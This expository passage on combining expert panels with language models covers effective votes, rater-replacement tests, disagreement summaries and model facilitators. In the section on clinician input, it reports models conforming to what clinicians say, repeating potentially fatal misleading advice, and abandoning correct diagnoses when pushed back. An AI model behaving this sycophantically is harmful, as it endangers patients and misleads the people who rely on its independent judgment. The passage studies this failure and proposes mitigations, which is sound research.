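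*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to the labels that safety researchers need, such as whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Three online workers judged each of 3,957 items. Their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the workers' answer was right on 12.7% of items and only the model's on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 78.0%.

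No practical method came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The methods fell short because confidence didn't reliably indicate which source was right. The model's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and agreement among the workers scored 0.64 at separating theirs. The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which models did poorly, so human corrections may help less on other tasks.

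These experiments involved choosing between two answers, whereas a panel of several experts and a model can decide by majority vote. They also reveal little about specialists, who should catch more of a model's errors than online workers do. The evidence on specialists is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in forecasting the success of new ventures, where averaging the best human expert's forecasts with Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave no improvement over the model alone. *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* found that a model reading radiology reports beat individual radiologists on the first diagnosis but had no statistically significant advantage over their consensus. This is a reason to compare a model with a whole panel before concluding that the experts have nothing to add.

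In *RareLens* (2026), physicians who used a model for rare diseases improved substantially but remained less accurate than the model alone. Because they saw the model's output, the study tested it as advice and not as a separate vote. A labeling project can check more directly what its experts add to the model by counting how often they are right on items the model gets wrong, using a sample with trustworthy reference labels.

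### Asking a second expert only when needed

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which one person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person only needs to judge the cases on which the first person and the AI disagree.

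With experts at 80%, a model at 85% and independent errors, the procedure is right on

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 91.2%

of items. The terms cover the items on which the first expert and the model are both right, those on which only the expert is, and those on which only the model is. The second expert has to look at 29% of items. The procedure therefore uses 1.29 expert judgments per item and slightly outperforms three experts without a model.

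Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets. Some came from dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and others from lay people judging reviews, headlines and videos. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's answer. The overall difference was about 4.5 percentage points.

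The simulation also showed that real errors are far from independent. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected its answer in only 47% of cases where it was wrong and the first person was right. Cases that mislead the AI seem to mislead many people too. The procedure improved accuracy overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases, so tiebreakers confirmed many more correct answers than wrong ones. In some datasets, though, the AI alone was more accurate.

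### Counting effective votes

A panel can hold many models and still contain few separate opinions. One way to measure this begins by recording, for each voter, which items that voter got wrong. The correlation between two voters' records is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors coincide no more often than chance would produce. For k voters, the number of effective votes is

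k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

With a mean correlation of 0 the formula gives k, and with a correlation of 1 it gives a single vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models amounts to. The models came from seven companies and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Panels of five of these models averaged 1.96 votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would amount to fewer than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, votes.

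Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy. The actual panel of nine language models reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong about 9% of the time.

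Kohli tried giving accurate models more weight and using Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each voter's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had more success combining 15 models' probability estimates for real-world events. A regression that combined the estimates, fitted to 160 past questions, was more accurate on 94 newer ones than equal averaging or any single model. One possible reason for the difference is that a regression can discount a model that repeats the others, while Dawid and Skene's method assumes that voters' errors are unrelated once the true label is known. Probabilities also carry more information than labels. Neither study included human votes in the panel.

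Effective votes measure how much a panel's opinions overlap, not how good they are, so two votes from excellent models can be worth more than five from careless people. The formula also works best when every pair of voters is about equally correlated, which is unlikely in a mixed panel. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human raters' combined answer. By the formula, two models are worth 1.25 votes, and a model plus the human answer is worth 1.42. This supports adding people to a model before adding a second model, as long as the people are reasonably accurate.

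Kohli's figures for human annotators on the three tests are 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes, all well above the models'. Part of this difference may come from how the correct label is chosen. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label and doesn't count as a shared error.

### Why 32 models can be worth two people or six

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a larger panel on the same kinds of questions and got very different numbers depending on which property of the panel they measured.

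| Property of the 32-model panel | Result across three tests |
|---|---|
| Overlap of errors, judged against one correct label | 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes |
| Closeness to the spread of human labels | equal to 2.3 to 3.8 people |
| Variety in how the models depart from human labels | equal to 4.2 to 6.5 people |

Kohli measured how much errors overlap, and the result is about the same even though the panel has more than three times as many models.

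The closeness measure shows how well the panel reproduces people's disagreement. Suppose 60% of people give an item label A, 30% label B and 10% label C, and all 32 models choose A. The panel is perfect for finding the majority label but poor for measuring how divided people are. Li and colleagues add up the squared differences between the panel's shares and people's, which here gives (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. A single randomly chosen person would have an expected error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and m people would have 0.54 / m. On this item, the panel is therefore about as accurate as two people, since 0.54 / 0.26 ≈ 2. The published figures average both errors over all items before dividing.

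The variety measure roughly counts the different patterns in how the models' labels depart from human labels. Different errors are useful only if they cancel out when the votes are combined, which this measure doesn't capture. Li and colleagues construct a small panel in which the underlying variety score rises by 14% while the panel's distance from the human labels grows by 25%. The figure of six people therefore doesn't show that 32 models can replace six experts.

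Overlap of errors is the most relevant measure for a panel that must settle on one label. Closeness to the spread of human judgments matters more when the disagreement is worth keeping, as with the psychiatrists' conflicting approaches to suicidal users. In both cases, more models of the same kind would add very little. Li and colleagues estimate that 32 models achieve 94% to 96% of the closeness that an unlimited number could.

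The most accurate individual models don't necessarily make the most accurate panel. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate models with models that ranked much lower but overlapped less with the rest. Panel accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a rater

In some projects, the model is meant to replace a person rather than join as an extra voter. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to make that replacement. The test requires at least three human raters who have all labeled the same sample of 50 to 100 items, but it does not require reference labels.

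1. Leave out one rater, say clinician A. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters agree with A and what share agree with the model.
2. Calculate how often the model matches the others at least as well as A does, and how often A matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than A's proportion minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the higher cost of human work, so a model can pass while being slightly worse than the person.
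4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the model matches the other clinicians better than A on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The model's proportion is 0.88 and A's is 0.92, a difference of 0.04 in A's favor. The test statistic is

t = (0.04 − ε) / (s / √100)

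where s, the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, is about 0.45. With a margin of 0.15, t is about −2.5 and the model wins against A. With a margin of 0.10, t is about −1.3, which isn't significant, and the model loses. The choice of margin can decide the outcome, so a project should fix it before looking at the data.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets, whose raters ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so newer models would probably pass more often.

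A model can pass the test without being useful as an additional voter. One that always gave the same label as the human majority would do very well, but its vote would never change a result. Rare labels distort the test, as they distort accuracy, because a model that always replies "no error" can match most raters on most items. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels.

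A more serious limit is that the test treats the other raters' labels as correct. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers contain a wrong dose, and all three clinicians miss all ten. A model that also misses them, and otherwise labels like the clinicians, ties with everyone and passes. A more accurate model, which catches all ten wrong doses but is otherwise identical to the first, scores worse than each clinician on those ten answers. It would fail with a margin of 0.10 and, after the correction for several tests, with a margin of 0.15 as well.

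This could easily happen, because Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters missed most of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Recruiting more raters with the same training would not help. Only a reference from outside the group, such as planted errors, can expose a bias they share.

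## Having the model summarize where experts disagree

When a panel's vote is close, someone has to review the case again and needs to know why the experts disagreed. A model can summarize all their comments. The main risk is that the summary leaves out the comment that matters most.

### What goes in and what comes out

The model receives each expert's label, the reason for it, and any evidence the expert cited, such as a sentence in the answer or a published guideline. It returns the points on which the experts agree and the points on which they conflict, with a short comment on each. Suppose the five clinicians from the earlier example left these notes about the chatbot's answer:

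| Clinician | Error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Matches the guideline on when to see a doctor |
| B | No | Clear and accurate |
| C | No | None given |
| D | Yes | The child's dose in the third sentence is twice the maximum |
| E | Yes | Sounds too confident |

A model might summarize the reviews as: "Most reviewers found the answer accurate. Some raised concerns about dosing and tone." This is accurate, but a reader can't tell that reviewer D made a claim anyone can check in a minute, while reviewer E expressed a preference about style. A more useful summary would be: "D reports that the dose in the third sentence is twice the maximum for a child. No other reviewer mentioned the dose. The prescribing information would settle the question."

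A model can omit or distort D's point in several ways. It may leave the point out because only one person raised it, and in most texts repetition is a fair sign of importance. It may group the point with a weaker complaint, as in the first summary. It may also treat silence as disagreement, writing that the clinicians "disagreed about the dose" when four of them never mentioned it and may not have checked it. If the model adds that the dose looks normal, it is acting as a sixth judge, and the reader sees its verdict before looking at the evidence.

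A summary of five one-line notes saves almost no time, so the adjudicator should read the notes instead. Summaries become more useful when each expert writes a page or the adjudicator has hundreds of disputed items to review.

### Summaries written to win agreement

Much of the interest in model-written group statements goes back to the Habermas Machine, a system built for political questions that Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts candidate group statements. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft, and the system looks for one with broad support. The participants then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

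The experiment took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes that the statements reflected dissenting views as well as the majority's.

This is a good result for politics, but expert labeling has a different aim. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the "common ground" that the system seeks as propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. Citizens can make progress on that basis. But the five clinicians might all accept the statement "the answer is mostly sound but could be more cautious" even though following the answer would give the child twice the maximum dose.

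Scientific peer review has a similar step, in which a senior reviewer combines several experts' comments on a paper into a meta-review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for researchers, reports that models often write diluted compromises when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution. It cites a test on 40 conference papers in which GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM-2, now several generations old, were useful for combining perspectives but struggled with nuanced judgments. A diluted compromise is particularly unhelpful to an adjudicator, who would be better off with a plain statement that the reviewers disagree.

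### How often models neglect minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models as summarizers of public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a model's summary, including how well it represented what they thought. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries from all 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62.

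To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

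The effect is consistent but small, and it was measured by a scoring model whose ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. The test also involved lay people, and any short summary of 1,000 opinions must leave most of them out. A summary of five clinicians' opinions has room for every reason they give, so I would not use these gaps to estimate how often a model would omit one.

 

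Participants who saw themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly, and the researchers suggest that this made their opinions easier to overlook. The same probably applies to expert panels. A clinician who writes "dose seems high?" may be right, but a model could easily give that note less weight than a colleague's confident "accurate".

### Deciding the content before writing the text

One remedy is to have something other than the model that writes the summary decide what the group thinks. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-step version of this on film reviews, where critics often contradict each other.

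1. A model turns each review into a list of simple beliefs, such as "plot: positive" or "pacing: negative". The researchers used seven fixed aspects, including the script, the performances and the film's overall success.
2. A formula, with no language model involved, combines the lists into one description of the film.
3. A model puts each combined belief into words and then joins the sentences into a paragraph. It has no say in which opinions to include.

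The second step compares every possible description ω with each critic's list Kᵢ. The distance d(ω, Kᵢ) measures how much the description disagrees with that critic, and the formula combines the distances into a total:

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

The description with the smallest total wins. If several tie, the method averages them, which can produce a "mixed" verdict on an aspect.

What happens to a lone dissenter depends on f. Suppose a form asks all five clinicians about the dose, and D answers "wrong" while the other four answer "correct". If f adds up the distances, the result is a majority vote on the dose, and "correct" wins because it contradicts one person while "wrong" contradicts four. If f takes the largest single distance, both descriptions score 1 and the result is "mixed", which would at least alert the adjudicator. In the table of notes above, however, only D mentioned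 the dose, so "Dose: wrong" contradicts no one and survives under either rule. Treating each aspect separately therefore protects an observation that others didn't make, but not always one that they reject.

Aghaebe and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries from 1 to 10 on criteria that included whether they made disagreements between critics explicit. When the models had to combine the reviews themselves, LLaMA models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 1.2 and 3.3 on this criterion. When the beliefs were combined in advance, they scored 6.4 and 6.8. The scores of two Qwen models hardly changed, since they were already 6.7 and 6.4. GPT-5 scored 6.7 when it worked directly from the reviews, but only 5.4 when the beliefs were combined first and it then fused the resulting statements.

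So the method mainly helps weak models, and a project that can afford a strong one may gain little. The fixed list of aspects is also a problem for expert panels. If the list has no entry for "dose", the first step discards D's observation. Even if it has one, "dose: negative" leaves out the figure and the sentence that an adjudicator would need to check. A labeling project could keep the separate steps but attach each expert's original note to the belief drawn from it.

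### A trial with 70 physicians

A faithful summary may not improve an expert's decision. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a system that compares a physician's analysis of a case with its own. The trial included 39 residents and 31 fully trained physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, and together they completed 254.

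The system was GPT-4 with a long custom prompt. The physician and the model each analyzed the case, and the model then produced a table of the candidate diagnoses. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the model or both, and gave a brief critique with the evidence for and against it. The physician could discuss the case with the model before submitting final answers.

The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In the model-first order, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the model-second order, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

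Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. The scale gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The percentages below are therefore shares of the available points, not of patients correctly diagnosed.

| Condition | Mean score | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
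| Conventional resources | 75% | First answers of the model-second group |
| Model second | 82% | Final answers of the same physicians |
| Model first | 85% | Final answers of the model-first group |
| Model alone | 87% | 30 of the model's analyses from the model-first group |

The model-first and model-second groups both scored higher than the group using conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two model groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the model-second group, a statistically significant difference. Neither group did better than the model alone.

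Physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the model went first and 688 when it went second. That difference was also not significant, but when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became significant. When the model went second, the time included the physician's unaided work, so these figures don't show how long it takes to read and use a summary.

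In the model-second group, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after they used the model and fell in 12 (8%). Most of the improvements were two points or more on a four-point scale, while all but one of the declines were a single point. The gains outweighed the losses, but anyone running a labeling project would want to know which items had got worse. The physicians themselves were unlikely to notice, since nearly all of them reported that the model's recommendations made them more confident.

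### What the trial can't separate

The 75% baseline consists of physicians' first answers rather than the answers of an independent control group. The same physicians then got a second look at the case, and some of them might have improved by thinking again without any help. The model-first group, which consisted of different people, also beat the baseline, so a second look is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

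A bigger difficulty is that every physician had access to both the model's diagnosis and the comparison. No group received only the diagnosis, or only a comparison of human opinions. Since the model alone scored 87%, physicians could have reached 82% or 85% just by adopting some of its answers.

Everett and colleagues argue that physicians improved because of how the system was designed. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, physicians who used ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly, although the model alone did about as well as in the new trial. This comparison gives their argument some support, but the two trials involved different people at different times. About 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones.

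Some details of the new trial also suggest that the comparison table did not have a large effect. The table was optional for the model-first group, which scored at least as well as the model-second group. In the model-second group, the system failed to produce the table in 10% of cases.

The system also made mistakes about the evidence. In one case it reported a fever, although the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician noticed the error, and the model withdrew the claim. An adjudicator who read only the summary could not catch such an error.

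The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians do better with a capable model than without one, at least on written cases. It is only weak evidence about summaries for expert panels, because each case had just one human opinion and the model compared that opinion with its own. That is a much less neutral position than summarizing five people's comments.

### When the experts' opinions shape the model's

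The comparison table had a column for diagnoses that both the physician and the model had proposed. Such agreement supports a diagnosis only if the model reached its answer independently, but readers naturally take it as support either way.

Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 cases, 29 from each order. When the physician went first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though the prompt had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. When the model went first, the figure was 3%, even though those physicians could have borrowed from the model's list. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, but a difference of this size is hard to attribute to chance.

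If the model repeats clinician B's view that the answer is accurate, the summary will present one opinion as two. On a voting panel, this kind of repetition adds almost nothing to the number of effective votes.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the effect on a larger scale, with simulated conversations in place of live physicians. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning before it answers. Each model analyzed every case under three conditions, 20 times each:

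- with the case alone;
- with an expert's notes, which included the correct diagnosis and appropriate next steps;
- with misleading notes, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly choose, some of them harmful.

The researchers told the models to do their own analysis in every condition. Even so, the share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the model had seen the expert's notes. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

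After reading the expert's notes, models included the correct diagnosis in their lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain is copying, since the notes contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading notes lowered the average rate by 5.4 points, and the decline was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it.

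The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%.

This matters a great deal for the model's own comments, but less for the part of a summary that reports the experts' views, where the model's job is to repeat what they wrote. If three clinicians have written that an answer is fine, a model's comment that the evidence favors the majority may only restate the majority's opinion.

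### Keeping the model's comments independent

The simplest precaution is to have the model assess the item before it sees any expert's comments, and to save that assessment. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that readily conform to what a clinician tells them. The model can work while the experts make their first pass, provided they don't see its assessment during that pass, so this doesn't have to slow anyone down.

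Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also worked well. Misleading notes reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5 without reasoning listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence to say that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning closed that gap without reducing the benefit of good notes. This also worked for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it was less reliable against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 still repeated many of the steps that could cause severe harm or death.

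A third approach is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. On average, models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run but only 5.3% in most runs. Part of this drop comes from the stricter count, since a step counts toward the first figure even if it appears in only one of 20 runs. The filter also kept 73% of the helpful steps.

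A majority filter could harm summaries of disagreement, though. If a model mentions the wrong dose in only eight of 20 summaries, the filter removes that point even though the adjudicator needs it. It would be safer to apply the filter only to the model's own recommendations and to keep every point an expert made.

A model that starts out independent of the experts may not stay so, because they may argue with its summary. Lopez and colleagues used simulated clinicians to challenge models' diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis in 100% of cases when the clinician argued for the right one, and a right diagnosis in 97% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up wrong diagnoses in about 27% of cases and right ones in about 6%. An adjudicator can therefore infer almost nothing about who is right when GPT-4o changes its diagnosis. A change by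 GPT-5 is more informative but happens less often.

### Summaries for the person who decides

Peer review is the closest existing match to an expert panel with an adjudicator. Several specialists judge the same paper, they often disagree, and a senior researcher who has read their comments recommends a decision.

The largest attempt to use model-written summaries in peer review was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2025) announced that models would summarize reviewers' discussions, highlighting where they agreed and disagreed. Under AAAI's instructions for reviewers, only the senior committee member and the area chair responsible for a paper would see the summary, and only after the discussion had closed, so it could not influence the reviewers. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*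 (2025), people still made all the decisions.

The summary was also meant to cover a review that an AI system had written for the same paper. A model summarizing a dispute that involves another model might give that model's points more space than they deserve. A neutral check would be to count how many of each reviewer's points appear in the summary.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed the participants afterwards and received 5,834 responses. The questionnaires were about individual reviews, so the ratings don't show whether the summaries helped anyone decide. Only 575 of the responses came from the senior members and area chairs the summaries were meant for.

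The results for the AI-written reviews give an indirect reason for caution. Participants rated them better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasize minor issues, and summarizing a disagreement depends mainly on telling major points from minor ones. This may be easier, though, for a model that has the reviewers' own comments to work from than for one that has only the paper.

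In a smaller project at the University of California, San Francisco, a model condensed three reviewers' comments on each education research grant proposal into feedback for the applicants. Program leaders had previously done this by hand, and UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* describes a 2024 pilot in which the team compared the two versions. One aim was to eliminate redundancy, which suits applicants, but an adjudicator would want to know whether one reviewer or all three had raised a point.

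*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) also presents a method to help meta-reviews handle conflict better, by weighing reviewers' opinions according to how reliable their supporting evidence is. Two people compared its meta-reviews with those of other methods for 104 papers, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated it highest for recognizing disagreement and for resolving it sensibly, and their ratings agreed well (kappa 0.72). Clinician D needs this kind of weighing rather than a count of how many experts hold each view. But the raters judged the quality of the text, and a meta-review can resolve a conflict coherently and still reach the wrong conclusion.

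*ReviewMap* (2026) proposes letting the area chair resolve reviewers' disagreements. Three models classify what each review comment does, for example whether it makes a claim about the paper or judges the value of its contribution. The display would show the original comment beside each model's vote and mark the classification as contested if only two of the three agreed. This happened for 11.3% of comments. In one example, four reviewers scored a paper 2, 4, 6 and 8. The system marked one of their concerns as grounded and another as unresolved, and showed both alongside the authors' replies.

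This is still a design sketch, with no measurements of whether area chairs decide better or faster with it. But it addresses the problem of the lost dose, because an adjudicator who doubts a line in the summary can read the clinician's own words next to it. A project could test the idea cheaply by planting errors that only one expert on each panel knows about, then giving half of the adjudicators the summary and the other half the raw comments. Comparing how many planted errors each group catches, and how long each group takes, would measure the summary's effect.

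## Having the model run the discussion

A model that follows the discussion as it happens can prompt clinician C for a reason, or prompt A and B to say whether they checked the dose. A summary reaches the adjudicator after the experts have finished, when it is too late to get these answers. The main experiments with such facilitators used members of the public recruited online, not expert panels, and their results on accuracy conflict.

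### Managing a discussion without joining it

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two kinds of intervention a facilitator can make. Process interventions organize the discussion, for example by keeping time, summarizing what people have said or inviting quiet members to speak ("C, you haven't given a reason yet"). Content interventions add the facilitator's own judgment or information ("the dose looks too high"). A model that goes on to defend its own answer is acting as another panelist and is no longer facilitating.

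A pure process role is appealing because the model doesn't have to be good at medicine. It only has to detect that C has been silent, and if the clinicians then agree on a label, the judgment is still theirs. In practice, managing the discussion is hard to separate from influencing its content. "D says the dose is too high. Has anyone else checked it?" contains no opinion from the model, but it directs attention to one claim out of several. If the model had picked E's remark about tone instead, the clinicians might have spent their six minutes on that.

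### The hidden-profile task

Most of the evidence on whether facilitators improve decisions comes from the hidden-profile task, which psychologists have used since the 1980s. A group has to pick the best of several options. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The researchers distribute the facts so that the group can identify the best option only if members share the facts that they alone have.

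*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates:

| | Known to all three judges | Known to only one judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's strengths | 0 | 6 (two per judge) | 6 |
| A's weaknesses | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B's strengths | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B's weaknesses | 0 | 6 (two per judge) | 6 |

Candidate A is clearly better, but each of the three judges sees two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B. If they voted without discussion, they would all choose B, the worse candidate.

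Discussion often fails to bring out facts that only some members have, because people talk mostly about the facts that everyone has and discount facts that count against their first choice. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups whose members each had only part of the information (a "hidden profile") were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

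Clinicians have the same problem. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a medical student, and showed each member a different version of a video interview with the same patient. The teams mentioned shared information more often than unique information, and they gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often for hidden-profile cases than for control cases. A review, *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, found that physician groups diagnosed more accurately when prompted to pool all their information before deciding. A facilitator could easily give that prompt.

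### How far a labeling panel resembles the task

Some expert meetings do have hidden profiles. *Zoom and its Discontents*, on decisions in pediatric cardiology, points out that one member of a team may be the only person who knows how the patient is currently doing. On a labeling panel, by contrast, everyone reads the same item, so if it contains a wrong dose, every clinician has that dose on screen.

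Panelists differ in what they noticed and what they already knew. The retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues, for example, corrected one another by pointing to a lesion or a speck of dust. Such a panel can check D's claim by looking at the third sentence, while a hidden-profile group has to take a member's word for what is on that member's sheet. The panel's disadvantage is that D may assume everybody saw the dose and decided it was fine, whereas participants in hidden-profile experiments usually learn that their colleagues may hold different facts, which gives them a reason to share.

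Another difference is that researchers arrange the facts in the experiments so that first impressions mislead. Most real items don't mislead a whole panel, so a facilitator has less to fix on average than in the laboratory. When experts have the same facts but apply different standards, as the three psychiatrists who disagreed about suicidal users did, a facilitator may have no missing fact to draw out. The experiments are therefore most relevant to disagreements in which someone has overlooked something.

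### More information but no better decisions

Alsobay's team ran the larger of two trials with hidden profiles. They recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. With favorable facts counted as +1 and unfavorable facts as −1, Eldoron scored 6 across all the facts and Myloria scored 2. On the facts each member saw, however, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members started with a reason to prefer the same wrong city.

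The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions:

- no facilitator;
- a single message at the start, which encouraged members to share everything they knew;
- a human facilitator, who was a sixth recruit and not a professional;
- GPT-4o as facilitator.

Both kinds of facilitator had to make sure that everyone was heard and keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. GPT-4o received the transcript and the time remaining. It posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

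GPT-4o did get people to share more. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The human facilitators and the opening message made no significant difference to the number of facts mentioned. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, with lines such as "Red, we haven't heard from you", while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

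But the extra facts didn't lead to better choices.

| Facilitation | All five members added a new fact | Facts mentioned favored the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The third column shows how often Eldoron would have won if the group had chosen by adding up the facts its members mentioned. The differences between conditions in the last two columns are not statistically significant. With 70 groups in each condition, the eight-point drop from no facilitator to GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a small benefit from the model is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

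Comparing the last two columns shows that in at least 40% of the groups GPT-4o facilitated, the facts in the chat favored Eldoron and the group still chose another city. When choosing between Myloria and Eldoron, groups gave nearly twice as much weight to Myloria's score as to Eldoron's. This fits the idea that members kept judging the new facts in light of their first choice. Alsobay and colleagues quote an older paper on the same problem, which says that a group can be led to information but not made to think.

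The model facilitator may also have taken up time members needed to think. GPT-4o wrote roughly 550 words in ten minutes, spread over about seven messages, while a human facilitator wrote about 80 words in total. Participants rated the model better at drawing out and summarizing information, but also more distracting, and some felt rushed or singled out.

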